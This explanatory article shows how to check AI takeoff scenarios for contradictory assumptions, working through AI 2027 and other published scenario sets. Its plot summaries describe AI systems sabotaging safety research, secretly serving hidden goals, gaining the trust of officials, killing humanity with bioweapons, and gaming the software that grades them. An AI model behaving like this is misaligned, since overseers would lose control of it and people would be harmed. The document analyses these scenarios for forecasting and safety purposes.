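# Checking AI takeoff scenarios for internally inconsistent assumptions

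## What it means for a takeoff scenario to contradict itself

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, whether that takes months or decades. A takeoff scenario describes one way this could happen: which companies or states build the systems, how fast the systems improve, what governments do, and who holds power and property afterwards. Its author doesn't claim that it is the most likely future. But any scenario requires many assumptions, and some of them may be incompatible. Futures studies, the field that develops methods for thinking about the future, has formal ways of finding such contradictions. Using them on AI scenarios first requires distinguishing contradictions from assumptions that are merely unlikely, unwelcome or strange.

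### Why people write scenarios of takeoff

Forecasters can predict a date instead of writing a scenario. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected such dates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, and found that they varied widely. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that do people's work at least as well as people. In a similar survey a year later, the median was 2047. The second survey also included a question about the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, and the median answer was 2116.

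Even a reliable date would leave out most of what a government needs to know, such as whether one developer or ten will have the technology. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to use forecasts as inputs to scenarios. Defence planners already work this way. They prepare for a possible war even when they disagree about how likely it is.

Takeoff scenarios vary in form. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed narrative in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote a set of scenarios for policymakers, who were hearing conflicting reports about what AI can do. An essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel is closer to an economic argument, but it also rests on a scenario in which machines do all the work and people still own things. The word "scenario"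 is loose enough to cover all of these. *Defining scenario* (2018) records a long-standing complaint among futures scholars that hardly any technique in their field has caused so much confusion.

### Taking a scenario apart

To check a scenario for contradictions, the checker first has to break its story into factors and states. A factor is one question about the future that the scenario must answer, and a state is one of the possible answers. Choosing one state for every factor gives a combination, which is the basic outline of a scenario. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, calls these variables, values and configurations, and other authors use other names.

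A toy example needs only three factors with two states each.

| Factor | One state | Another state |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead is the leading developer? | narrow gap | decisive gap |
| Who can run the strongest AI? | its developer only | anyone who downloads it |
| How long does takeoff last? | months | decades |

A decisive gap here means a lead so large that its holder could overpower all rivals and its own government. The table allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. An author could write a consistent story around "Narrow gap, anyone who downloads it, decades", but would struggle to write one around "Decisive gap, anyone who downloads it, months".

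### Four kinds of clash

Inconsistencies in a takeoff scenario can come from definitions, causes, the order of events or the author's own values. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, sorts inconsistencies into logical, empirical and normative ones. For scenarios that unfold over time, it helps to split the empirical ones into assumptions that undermine each other and events that come in an impossible order.

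A logical clash occurs when the definitions of two states exclude each other, so it can be spotted without any knowledge of the world. Ritchey's example comes from a model of Swedish bomb-shelter policy in the mid-1990s, in which one factor had the state "only largest cities" and another had the state "all get same shelter quality". One factor came from a feasibility study and the other from a government programme. Takeoff scenarios are prone to the same error, because an author may well borrow the technology from one forecast and the politics from another. A scenario contains a logical clash if it gives a company a decisive lead and later mentions a rival too strong for that company to overpower.

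Some apparent contradictions disappear once the author defines the terms. Sarma and colleagues describe two meanings of "slow" and "fast" takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls takeoff fast if AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes to days, and slow if that takes decades or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose weaker AI has already produced that four-year doubling when a laboratory's system goes from human level to superintelligence in two days. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's, so a scenario can call it both without contradicting itself.

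In a causal clash, the definitions are compatible, but one assumption undermines the other in practice. For example, a decisive gap clashes with an AI that anyone can download, because a developer that publishes its strongest system gives its rivals the main thing that put it ahead. The clash may be weaker if the developer still owns most of the world's computing hardware and can run far more copies than anyone else. Evidence can weaken or remove a causal clash in this way, but not a logical one. Ritchey makes a similar point about disaster planning, where "earthquake" clashes with "prevent the hazard from occurring" only because nobody can prevent earthquakes yet. Ritchey also counts pairs as empirically incompatible when they are merely very improbable, so the person doing the check has to decide where to set the threshold. Some causal clashes appear only when three or more states are combined.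 Cross-impact balance, a method of adding up how all the factors push on each one, was designed to handle these cases.

A temporal clash puts an event before something it needs. For example, a scenario might have a developer train AI systems in March on a new generation of chips that those same systems design in June. The systems and the chips can both exist in December without contradiction, so anyone who checks only the end state will miss the error in the order of events.

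Only logical, causal and temporal clashes make a takeoff scenario inconsistent. In a normative clash, the two states could occur together, but the author thinks they should not. In a model that Ritchey built for Swedish rescue services, fire chiefs ruled out pairing specialised equipment with inadequate training. They said openly that a rescue service could have one without the other, but that this was bad policy. Ruling out the pair made sense because the model was meant to find good ways of preparing for chemical accidents. A takeoff scenario has a different purpose, so an author who rules out "decisive gap" together with "held by a company that answers to nobody" because the pair seems appalling leaves out a danger that could still occur. Ritchey warns against ideological arguments presented as evidence.

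### Consistent, plausible, probable

A scenario is consistent if its parts can all be true together, which is a weaker requirement than plausibility. For example, a scenario in which every AI developer on Earth voluntarily stops work tomorrow and nobody cheats for sixty years is consistent, but it is hardly plausible, because few people could describe a believable route to it from the present. Plausibility is a judgement about such routes, and reasonable people differ over it. Probability differs from both because it is a number and has to obey arithmetic.

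A consistent scenario can also look odd. Sarma and colleagues discuss a future in which AI improves very fast inside laboratories while the economy barely changes. Both can happen together because a laboratory can hold back what it has built and old institutions can be slow to use it, though a reader may at first expect such powerful systems to transform business. Some people find this future especially worrying because outsiders would see little of what was happening.

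A scenario also does not become inconsistent when forecasters come to expect its events later. The *AI 2027* team has since moved its median estimates later, towards 2030. The team changed its view of what is probable, which doesn't settle whether the events in the story are consistent with each other.

The gap between consistency and probability grows with every detail. Take a scenario with ten steps, and suppose that each step has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole is the product of the ten:

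P(all ten steps) = 0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

If a takeoff story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the full story has about an 11% chance of coming true, even though each step is likely and no steps contradict each other. Because each 80% is conditional on the earlier steps, the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The chance falls to 41% after four steps. For the full story to have an even chance of coming true, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

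The 11% is the probability of one exact sequence of steps, and the ending may be much more likely than that. If eight other routes lead to the same ending, each with a 5% chance of happening, and all the routes are mutually exclusive, the ending has a probability of about 51%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one disaster scenario therefore doesn't show that disaster is unlikely, because it leaves out the other routes. Even the future that does happen would almost certainly have looked improbable if described in detail beforehand.

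### The conjunction fallacy

Under the conjunction rule of probability theory, two things together can never be more probable than either one alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(B). People readily break this rule when they reason about stories, as Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken, a philosophy graduate and a veteran of anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. When Linda was introduced only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody got the order right.

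Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were working analysts, and many used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Their mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred, in this case a suspension after an invasion, and that this higher figure then pulls up their estimate for cause and effect together.

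A takeoff scenario contains many such reasons. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* asks readers how many details their favourite futurist tacks on to a prediction.

Researchers disagree about how deep the error goes. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that many such biases disappear when the experimenter asks about frequencies instead of probabilities. The original experiments partly support him. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure than the first. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. The change of wording therefore removed much of the fallacy, but not all of it. A reader of takeoff scenarios can similarly ask in how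 many of 100 imagined futures the whole story happens, although imagined futures are harder to count than men, and the experiments did not test this use.

Using an AI model to check a scenario doesn't guarantee a correct result. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that a model called Jev answered a classic conjunction problem correctly in all 500 trials, then answered an edited version incorrectly in all 500. The model seems to have learned the famous puzzle without learning the rule behind it.

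### Why readers miss the clashes

People who work on AI forecasting disagree about the value of detailed scenarios. According to a review by Sarma and colleagues, proponents argue that specific milestones force critics to say which step they find implausible, and sceptics answer that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The review names nobody on either side, and language models drafted most of its prose, which the RAND team then checked and revised. It is therefore better evidence that both views exist than of how many people hold them.

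Both views can be right. A dated sequence of events gives a critic specific claims to dispute, which a vague warning about AI does not. But a critic may accept each step and still object to the scenario, and the sceptics' remark covers two different objections of this kind. The steps may be compatible but unlikely to all happen, as in the 11% example. Or two of the steps may be unable to occur in the same world, which makes the scenario impossible however plausible each step is separately. The proponents' challenge to name the weak step doesn't address either objection, because both concern how the steps combine.

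Readers do notice blunt contradictions. When Tversky and Kahneman tested the statement that a man called Bill "is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby", people rated it less probable than either half. People often committed the conjunction fallacy, however, when the description combined bank teller and feminist, whose stereotypes are only mildly at odds. The contradictions that remain in a serious scenario are likely to be mild too, since an author or editor will have caught the blunt ones.

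Good writing makes contradictions in a scenario harder to see. A lawyer who fills the gaps in a case with guesses about motive makes the case more coherent and, as Tversky and Kahneman point out, less probable. A scenario writer does much the same by giving each event a cause, usually in the paragraph just before it, so that the reader always has a reason to accept what happens next. If a company gains a decisive lead in chapter two and a court breaks it up in chapter nine, each event may have a convincing cause nearby, and the reader may never compare the two. Ten assumptions form 45 pairs, and a reader who checks only whether each assumption fits with the one before it has checked nine of those pairs.

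## Turning a written scenario into factors and states

The first step in checking a scenario is to list its assumptions. This is harder than it sounds because a takeoff scenario is mostly story. Some assumptions appear as events, some are in footnotes, and others are unstated because the author never considered the alternative. *AI 2027* is useful for practice because it is long, gives a month for most events, and has two endings that branch from a single vote.

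### The plot of *AI 2027*

The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in America and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next. In February 2027 China steals the company's best model, Agent-2. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. DeepCent is two months behind. Agent-4 has goals that its makers didn't intend, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. Someone leaks their memo to the press. The US government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives, which must decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4.

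In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and officials and generals come to depend on Agent-5's advice. In 2028 the United States and China quickly build robot factories and weapons, each at the urging of its own AI. A year later the two countries agree to replace both AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the old AIs' goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

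In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains new models whose reasoning people can read. The president makes OpenBrain's five nearest American rivals sell it most of their computing hardware, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, that appears to do what the committee wants. China's AI secretly betrays its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. The US vice president wins the November 2028 election, many people become very rich, and around 2030 a bloodless coup in China leads to democratic elections.

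Kokotajlo's team wrote the story forwards, one period at a time, asking what would happen next. They started again many times until they found the result plausible. This method mostly compares neighbouring events, so inconsistencies between events far apart in time can remain.

### Finding what the author left unsaid

The checker starts with a list of events, each with its date and source passage, and asks what must stay unchanged for each event to happen. In the slowdown ending, for example, OpenBrain buys car factories in early 2028 and can pay with a fraction of a percent of its own shares. The sellers must believe that a share will still entitle them to something in a few years, when machines do nearly all the work. The story contains no argument for this, so the checker records "people's property claims survive" as an assumption.

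The same question applies to things that don't happen. In July 2027, US officials believe that a model OpenBrain has just released could help terrorists destroy civilisation if they got hold of a copy. Three years later, in the race ending, a plague spreads unnoticed through major cities, although medicine can by then cure most diseases. Apparently nobody has used those three years to install sensors or air filters that would have caught it. A possible defence is that Consensus-1 controls the industry that would make such equipment. But that argument doesn't appear in the main story, so the checker should record the assumption as unstated.

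Footnotes and appendices count as part of the scenario. For example, *AI 2027* says in its main text for February 2027 that only the executive branch can stop OpenBrain. A footnote explains that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. This assumption about law affects everything that follows in the scenario.

A list of unstated assumptions could go on indefinitely, because every event also depends on things nobody doubts, such as the sun continuing to shine. An assumption belongs on the list if a sensible person could expect the opposite and the opposite would change a later event. Software can do part of this work. *Polyscene* (2026) presents a scenario-planning engine and also describes an earlier program by Davis that extracts a fuzzy cognitive map (a diagram of what influences what) from documents. Such a program starts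 from what the documents contain, so a person probably still has to find the unstated assumptions.

### Wording the states

Each assumption on the list becomes a factor, and its states should be worded so that two strangers who know the same facts about the world in 2030 would pick the same one. "AI is very powerful" is too vague, because one of them might take it to mean an AI that programs well and the other an AI that can defeat an army.

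A lead stated as a precise number of months can also mislead, because the progress made in a month grows as AI speeds up research. In mid-2026 DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain, which at OpenBrain's speed that year equals only about nine months of research without AI. In September 2027 DeepCent is two months behind, but OpenBrain's algorithms are improving about fifty times as fast as they would without AI, so those two months equal roughly 100 months of ordinary research, or more than eight years. A state worded as "less than a year ahead" would treat the two leads as the same, so it is better to describe a lead by what its holder can do with it.

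The states of a factor must also be mutually exclusive. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) divides the future of AI into 14 factors, some of which have overlapping states. High-level AI arrives "before 2040" in one state and "between 2035 and 2070" in the next, so a system that arrives in 2037 fits both. The competition factor treats monopolisation by technology companies and an arms race between countries as alternatives, but the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has something close to both. A coder who must choose one will leave out something true about the story and miss any inconsistency that involves it.

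Another common fault is to combine the answers to two separate questions in one state. The state that Kilian and colleagues call "misuse" combines more frequent cyberattacks with AI that pursues the goals its developers intend. That factor therefore has no state for a world where cyberattacks are more frequent and AI does not reliably pursue those goals.

Missing factors do the most damage because they can't be detected from the results. None of the 14 factors covers whether courts can restrain the leading developer, whether people keep their property, or who has defences against AI-made weapons. A scenario could contradict itself on all three points and still pass a check based on those 14 factors.

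### Five factors for the worked examples

The obvious remedy is to add factors, but this quickly increases the work. With n factors of two states each, there are 2ⁿ combinations. There are also n(n − 1)/2 pairs of factors, each with four pairs of states, which makes 2n(n − 1) pairs of states to judge. Ten such factors give 1,024 combinations and 180 pairs of states.

Published studies vary widely in how many factors and states they use. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of how human civilisation might develop and what traces of it astronomers elsewhere could detect, starts from three factors for economy, politics and society. These have two, four and two states, which gives 16 combinations and 20 pairs of states. The Centre for Future Generations used nine factors for its AI scenarios. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026)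 has 15 factors with three states each, which gives more than 14 million combinations and 945 pairs. One person spending a minute on each pair would need almost 16 hours to check them all.

Five two-state factors give 2⁵ = 32 combinations and 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 pairs of states, which is few enough to work through by hand. In the table, "the leader" means whoever actually controls the strongest AI, which may be a company, a government, a committee or the AI itself.

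| Factor | One state | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | **Narrow:** a rival or the leader's own government could still resist it | **Decisive:** the leader could overpower all rivals and its own government if it chose to |
| Law | **Binds the leader:** courts, legislatures and elections can in fact constrain it | **Nominal:** these institutions may still exist, but they cannot constrain it |
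| Defences | **Widespread:** most governments and operators of vital services have protections built with recent AI | **Confined:** the leader has such protections and few others do |
| Property claims | **Honoured:** people can still use or sell what they owned before takeoff | **Ignored:** they cannot |
| Law-following AI | **Yes:** the strongest AI systems refuse illegal orders, even from the leader | **No:** they carry out such orders or pursue goals of their own |

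The defences factor records what defences people have installed. If "widespread" instead meant that most countries could repel an attack by the leader, it would exclude "decisive" by definition, and the check would only repeat what the coder had assumed. Keeping the two questions separate lets the coder use evidence to judge whether the states fit together.

The capability gap is the hardest of the five factors to observe because it concerns a fight that may never happen. A useful sign is whether the leader still bargains for things it would seize if it could. The five factors also omit much, including the speed of takeoff, and allowing only two states per factor is coarse.

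### Coding both endings

The next table gives the factor states for the two endings of *AI 2027* at the end of 2028 and 2030. "Guess" marks an entry where the text gives either no evidence or conflicting evidence.

| Factor | Race, 2028 | Race, 2030 | Slowdown, 2028 | Slowdown, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | narrow (guess) | decisive | narrow (guess) | decisive |
| Law | nominal | nominal | binds the leader (guess) | left open |
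| Defences | confined (guess) | confined | confined (guess) | confined (guess) |
| Property claims | honoured | ignored | honoured | honoured (guess) |
| Law-following AI | no | no | no (guess) | no (guess) |

In the race ending, the leader at the end of 2028 is Agent-5. It controls almost all of OpenBrain's computing power, and the authorities nearly always accept its recommendations, so the law is nominal even though Congress still meets. The gap is less clear because Agent-5 is far more capable than any human, but in 2029 it compromises with the Chinese AI because neither wants to fight the other. This suggests that Agent-5 couldn't easily overpower its rival, although an AI might also bargain to avoid heavy losses in a war it would win. By the end of 2030, Consensus-1 has no rival and almost no people are left, so questions about law and property hardly apply, and "nominal" and "ignored"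 are only the nearest fits.

The slowdown ending requires more guesses. The 2028 election goes ahead and is mostly fair, but this doesn't show whether the law binds the Oversight Committee, because the committee chose to keep the election fair and a leader who obeys the law by choice can act the same as one who has to. The entry is "binds" because committee members expected trouble from Congress, the courts and whistleblowers if they interfered. For 2030, an appendix describes two plausible futures, one in which the committee gives up its power and one in which it keeps it. The coder should carry both versions into the checks.

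It is also uncertain whether Safer-4 follows the law. OpenBrain's early models were told not to break it, and according to another appendix, developers could train AI to obey the law even during a coup attempt. But OpenBrain later ranks orders from the full committee above those of any individual leader, and the story never shows what Safer-4 would do if the committee gave an illegal order. China has well-protected data centres in 2028, but the story includes almost nothing about anyone else's defences.

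Nine of the twenty entries are guesses, seven of them in the slowdown ending, and one more is open. If each of these ten entries could go either way, the slowdown ending fits 16 of the 32 combinations at either date, while the race ending at the 2030 date fits only one. A clash in the slowdown ending may therefore come from the coder's guesses rather than from Kokotajlo's team. To check, the coder can repeat the test with the guesses reversed and attribute to the scenario only the clashes that remain.

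The choice of dates also matters. At the end of 2029 in the race ending, early investors are trillionaires and Consensus-1 already has no rival, so a decisive gap coexists with honoured property. That combination does not appear at either date in the table.

### A larger map of AI futures

The project by Kilian and colleagues is the closest large-scale example of this exercise. Kilian's early plan had 13 factors (called "dimensions") and 43 states ("conditions"). The finished paper has 14 factors. It reports 47 states but lists 46, and the listed states give 15,116,544 combinations.

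To find out which states mattered, the team surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums. It received 79 surveys on how likely each state was and 42 on how much it would affect society and security. A fast takeoff had the highest impact score, 88 out of 100, but scored only 45 for likelihood. The development of advanced AI in the United States, Europe or a close ally had the highest likelihood score, 78. The arrival of advanced AI in 20 to 40 years scored 66 for likelihood, against 42 for earlier and 43 for later. The scores date from 2022 and are ratings, not probabilities, since the three for timing add up to 151.

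The team then paired the states, averaged the scores in each pair, and had an algorithm sort the pairs into four groups. The team used these groups to write four futures. *Balancing Act* describes slow progress, with advanced AI arriving only after more than 40 years. *Accelerating Change* has a faster, competitive transition led by big companies. In *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, general intelligence emerges from many connected systems, and in *Emergence*, a fast takeoff happens inside one secretive programme during an arms race.

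Averaging the likelihoods of two states cannot show whether the states contradict each other. For example, one of the 14 factors has a state in which AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022, with a likelihood of 27. A fast takeoff to superintelligence has a likelihood of 45. The definitions make this pair impossible, but its average is 36, which is higher than the 33 for a slow takeoff on its own.

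A pairwise check would remove such pairs. Kilian's plan included one, and Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after they carried it out. But they print no grid of judgements and no list of excluded pairs. The 46 listed states also form only 981 pairs across different factors, fewer than the number reported to remain. The paper's appendix describes three additional "superintelligence scenarios". If these were a fifteenth factor, the total would be 981 + 3 × 46 = 1,119, one short of the reported figure. Most likely, the check removed duplicates and pairs within a single factor, and little or nothing else. The paper's example of an inconsistent pair is a state matched with itself, which fits this explanation.

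The paper does print correlations between survey scores, but these don't show whether two states can occur together. A fast takeoff has a strong negative correlation with arrival after more than 40 years, yet AI could still reach human level in 2070 and superintelligence a week later. A real contradiction also remains in the paper's scenarios. *Shadow Intelligent Networks* is described as a low-capability future, but it is built on a state whose definition includes superhuman systems.

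Later work doesn't seem to have filled the gap. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) cites a study by Kilian and others on network models of AI risk as forthcoming. Kilian (2024, last revised May 2025) proposes scenario mapping as part of a research agenda. Anyone checking which of the 981 pairs are consistent still has to judge them from scratch.

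## Checking assumptions two at a time

Once a scenario has been broken into factors and states, the simplest test is to take the states two at a time and ask whether both could be true together. This pairwise check is part of morphological analysis, which lists every combination of a problem's possible features and then discards those that cannot exist. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) traces the method to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, who developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. People have since applied it to subjects ranging from engineering design to creative writing. Zwicky called it "totality research" because it starts from all the possibilities rather than the few that somebody happened to think of.

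### Filling in the grid

The checker draws a grid in which every state meets every state of the other factors. The toy example from the start, with three factors of two states each, needs twelve judgements:

| | Narrow gap | Decisive gap | Developer only | Anyone who downloads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer only** | – | – | | |
| **Anyone who downloads it** | – | X | | |
| **Months** | – | – | – | – |
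| **Decades** | – | K | – | – |

In Ritchey's notation, a dash means the two states fit together, X means they cannot, and K means they could, but only just. The four empty cells pair a factor with itself, so they need no judgement.

In this grid, X marks the causal clash described earlier, between a decisive gap and an AI that anyone can download. K marks the combination of a decisive gap and a takeoff lasting decades. Rivals would have a long time to catch up, though a leader that strong might prevent them from trying.

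In the last step, the checker deletes every combination that contains a pair marked X. Two of the eight combinations pair a decisive gap with free downloads, so six remain. A stricter checker also deletes combinations that contain a pair marked K, which removes "decisive gap, developer only, decades" and leaves five.

Zwicky worked by hand and allowed only yes or no in each cell. Grades became practical in the mid-1990s, when software began to handle the record-keeping. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* uses four, from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. Its team had an AI model generate arguments about each pair, then judged the pairs themselves. Ritchey finds three grades enough for most problems and warns against finer scales than the available knowledge can support. Using grades also postpones a decision, because someone must later choose which grades rule out a combination.

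Before judging the cells for two factors, the checker should ask whether those factors affect each other directly. Ritchey writes that beginners tend to look for clashes everywhere and so forbid too much. For example, someone might put an X between free downloads and a treaty because they think free downloads prevent a decisive gap and governments sign a treaty only when they fear such a gap. That X would also delete the future in which governments sign a treaty after an accident, without anyone having considered it.

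Ritchey also advises writing down the reason for each judgement immediately, including any dash that isn't obvious. The group that filled in the grid will soon forget its reasons, and a reader may ask why a pair is impossible or ask for an example of how a permitted pair could come about.

### Why a few judgements remove so much

A forbidden pair rules out every combination that contains it. If one factor has *a* states and the other has *b*, the pair occurs in 1/(*ab*) of all combinations, or a quarter when each factor has two states.

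Further pairs remove less than a quarter of the original total if they overlap with earlier ones. For two-state factors, two forbidden pairs leave between 50% and 62.5% of the combinations. They leave 56.25%, or ¾ × ¾, if they have no factor in common. Ten such factors give 1,024 combinations, and five forbidden pairs that share no factors cut these to

1,024 × (¾)⁵ = 243

So five of the 180 cells in that grid rule out 781 combinations. This is why the method can handle problems far too large to inspect one combination at a time, but it also means that one careless X can wrongly rule out many combinations.

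The check usually removes at least 90% of the combinations. *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (Johansen, 2018) describes a case in which it removed over 98%. The Norwegian military wanted a complete set of threats to plan for, and a small group of experts described each threat by its actor, goal, method and means. These had four, four, eight and six possible states, which gives 768 combinations and 176 pairs of states. The group ruled out about two-thirds of the pairs, which left only 12 combinations.

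The group excluded combinations in which a state took military control of Norway's entire territory. States can do this to other states, but the group could find only one with a possible motive, Russia, and judged that it lacked the forces to do so then or in the foreseeable future. The group also held that overthrowing the Norwegian government, the gravest threat on the list, would require control of the whole territory. Its judgement about Russia's forces therefore eliminated every combination with that goal as well, a quarter of the original 768.

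Ritchey's software guards against this by rejecting any grid in which one state clashes with every state of another factor, as control of all Norway did with all four kinds of actor. The user has to add a state such as "none of the above", which keeps the problem visible. The Norway case also shows why an empirical exclusion needs a date. Armies take years to rebuild, but a judgement about what AI can't do may stop being true within months.

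### Nine factors and four rules

The fullest published use of the pairwise check on advanced AI comes from the Centre for Future Generations, which built its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It says it began with 25 factors, although its tables name only 22. It kept the nine that mattered most to policymakers and depended least on one another, each of which is a yes/no question.

| Factor | What "yes" means |
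|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated research | AI agents could speed up all of AI research at least threefold |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed AI models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Solved alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even where people can no longer check its work |
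| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Open weights | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| Arms race | The US and Chinese governments both run huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on the strongest AI |

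Two of the discarded factors are very important to takeoff. One was whether a developer had gone from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month. The Centre dropped it because such a fast jump would mainly make misaligned AI more likely. The other was whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, an ability the Centre expected to follow from superintelligence. Without these factors, the check cannot find clashes involving a sudden takeoff or a decisive military advantage.

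Nine yes/no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations and 144 pairs of states. The Centre looked for pairs and triplets of states to exclude, and published four rules with its reasons. Kilian and colleagues had published no such list, so these are the first rules that an outsider can test. The table applies them as printed.

| Rule | What it excludes | Removes on its own | Left after this rule and those above |
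|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | no automated research + no solved alignment | 128 | 384 |
| Arms race | arms race + no automated research | 128 | 320 |
| Open weights | open weights + no guardrails | 128 | 240 |
| Front-runner | clear front-runner + narrow US lead + no safety agreement | 64 | 210 |

The total can be checked another way. Automated research, alignment and the arms race have eight joint settings, of which the rules allow five. Open weights and guardrails have three permitted settings out of four, and the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement have seven out of eight. No rule mentions useful agents, so both answers stay open:

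5 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 210

This is 41% of the original 512, while Ritchey reports that between 1% and 10% usually survive. A large share normally survives in scenarios about the distant future, because little about it can be ruled out with confidence. The Centre's preference for independent factors also tends to increase the share, since factors that hardly affect each other rarely conflict.

### Testing the rules

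The Centre discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, but only the first of these reasons involves a contradiction.

The alignment rule, as printed, deletes futures without automated research in which alignment is unsolved. The Centre argues that AI is less likely to become powerful enough for misalignment to matter much if research isn't automated. That is a good reason to stop asking about alignment in these futures, but the rule instead keeps the ones in which alignment is solved. All 42 surviving combinations without automated research therefore include a method for controlling AI whose work people can no longer check.

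The Centre's own stories don't follow this rule. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five stories with two endings each. In *The Plateau*, AI hits technical limits and keeps learning to trick the software that grades it. In *Big AI*, agents speed up research by 50% in the early stage, with no mention of a threefold gain. Neither story includes a solution to alignment, so all four of their endings seem to fall among the excluded combinations. Ritchey's "not relevant" state would fix the rule. With it, each of the 42 slow combinations would cover both answers on alignment, and the total would still be 210.

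The open-weight rule is also about relevance, and the Centre says so. It left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because the misuse cases were more useful for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. That is a legitimate choice for an author who can write only ten endings, but a reader who assumed the remaining scenarios covered every possibility would wrongly conclude that powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse.

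The notation for this rule appears to be backwards. It excludes open weights *without* guardrails, which are the misuse cases the Centre meant to keep. Reversing it to exclude open weights *with* guardrails also leaves 210 combinations, but 70 of them are different, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. Even the reversed rule doesn't quite match what the Centre wanted, because the guardrails factor covers closed models and biological design tools, and safeguards on a closed model don't stop someone from misusing an open one. In the ending *Decentralised Mayhem*, a research collective breaks the safeguards of a downloadable model, uncensored versions spread online and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The nine factors cannot directly record this, so a yes-or-no factor for large-scale misuse would have been better.

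The front-runner rule is the only one of the four meant to exclude assumptions that contradict each other by definition. If an American company is at least a year ahead of everyone, America cannot be less than a year ahead of China. The Centre makes an exception for worlds with a safety agreement, presumably because an international developer might then be in front.

But the rule fails if the front-runner is Chinese. If a Chinese company leads the world by eighteen months, there is a clear front-runner, and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival because it is behind. Both answers are therefore "yes", without contradiction. A European front-runner could also coexist with a close contest between America and China.

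The Centre's table defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but its explanation of the rule defines it as "at least 1 year". Under the second definition, the rule would exclude scenarios in which an American company is a year ahead of everyone and America is a year ahead of China, even though the first implies the second. The table's definition must therefore be the intended one.

The factor would be better defined as who the front-runner is: nobody, an American developer, a Chinese developer or someone else. "American front-runner" and "narrow US lead" would then be a forbidden pair by definition, with or without an agreement.

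The arms-race rule is a judgement about plausibility. The Centre assumed that governments would probably not make AI a top security priority until AI was rapidly improving itself. Its own *Arms Race* story suggests otherwise. In mid-2026 of that story, a company shows American officials a model that finds unknown security holes in widely used software. The president starts a secret project with the three leading laboratories, and China answers with a state-led consortium. Research speeds up dramatically only from late 2027. The rule allows an arms race from that point, but the story seems to break the rule for about a year before it. Governments can race because they fear what AI will soon do, or because it is already good at something else they want, such as hacking.

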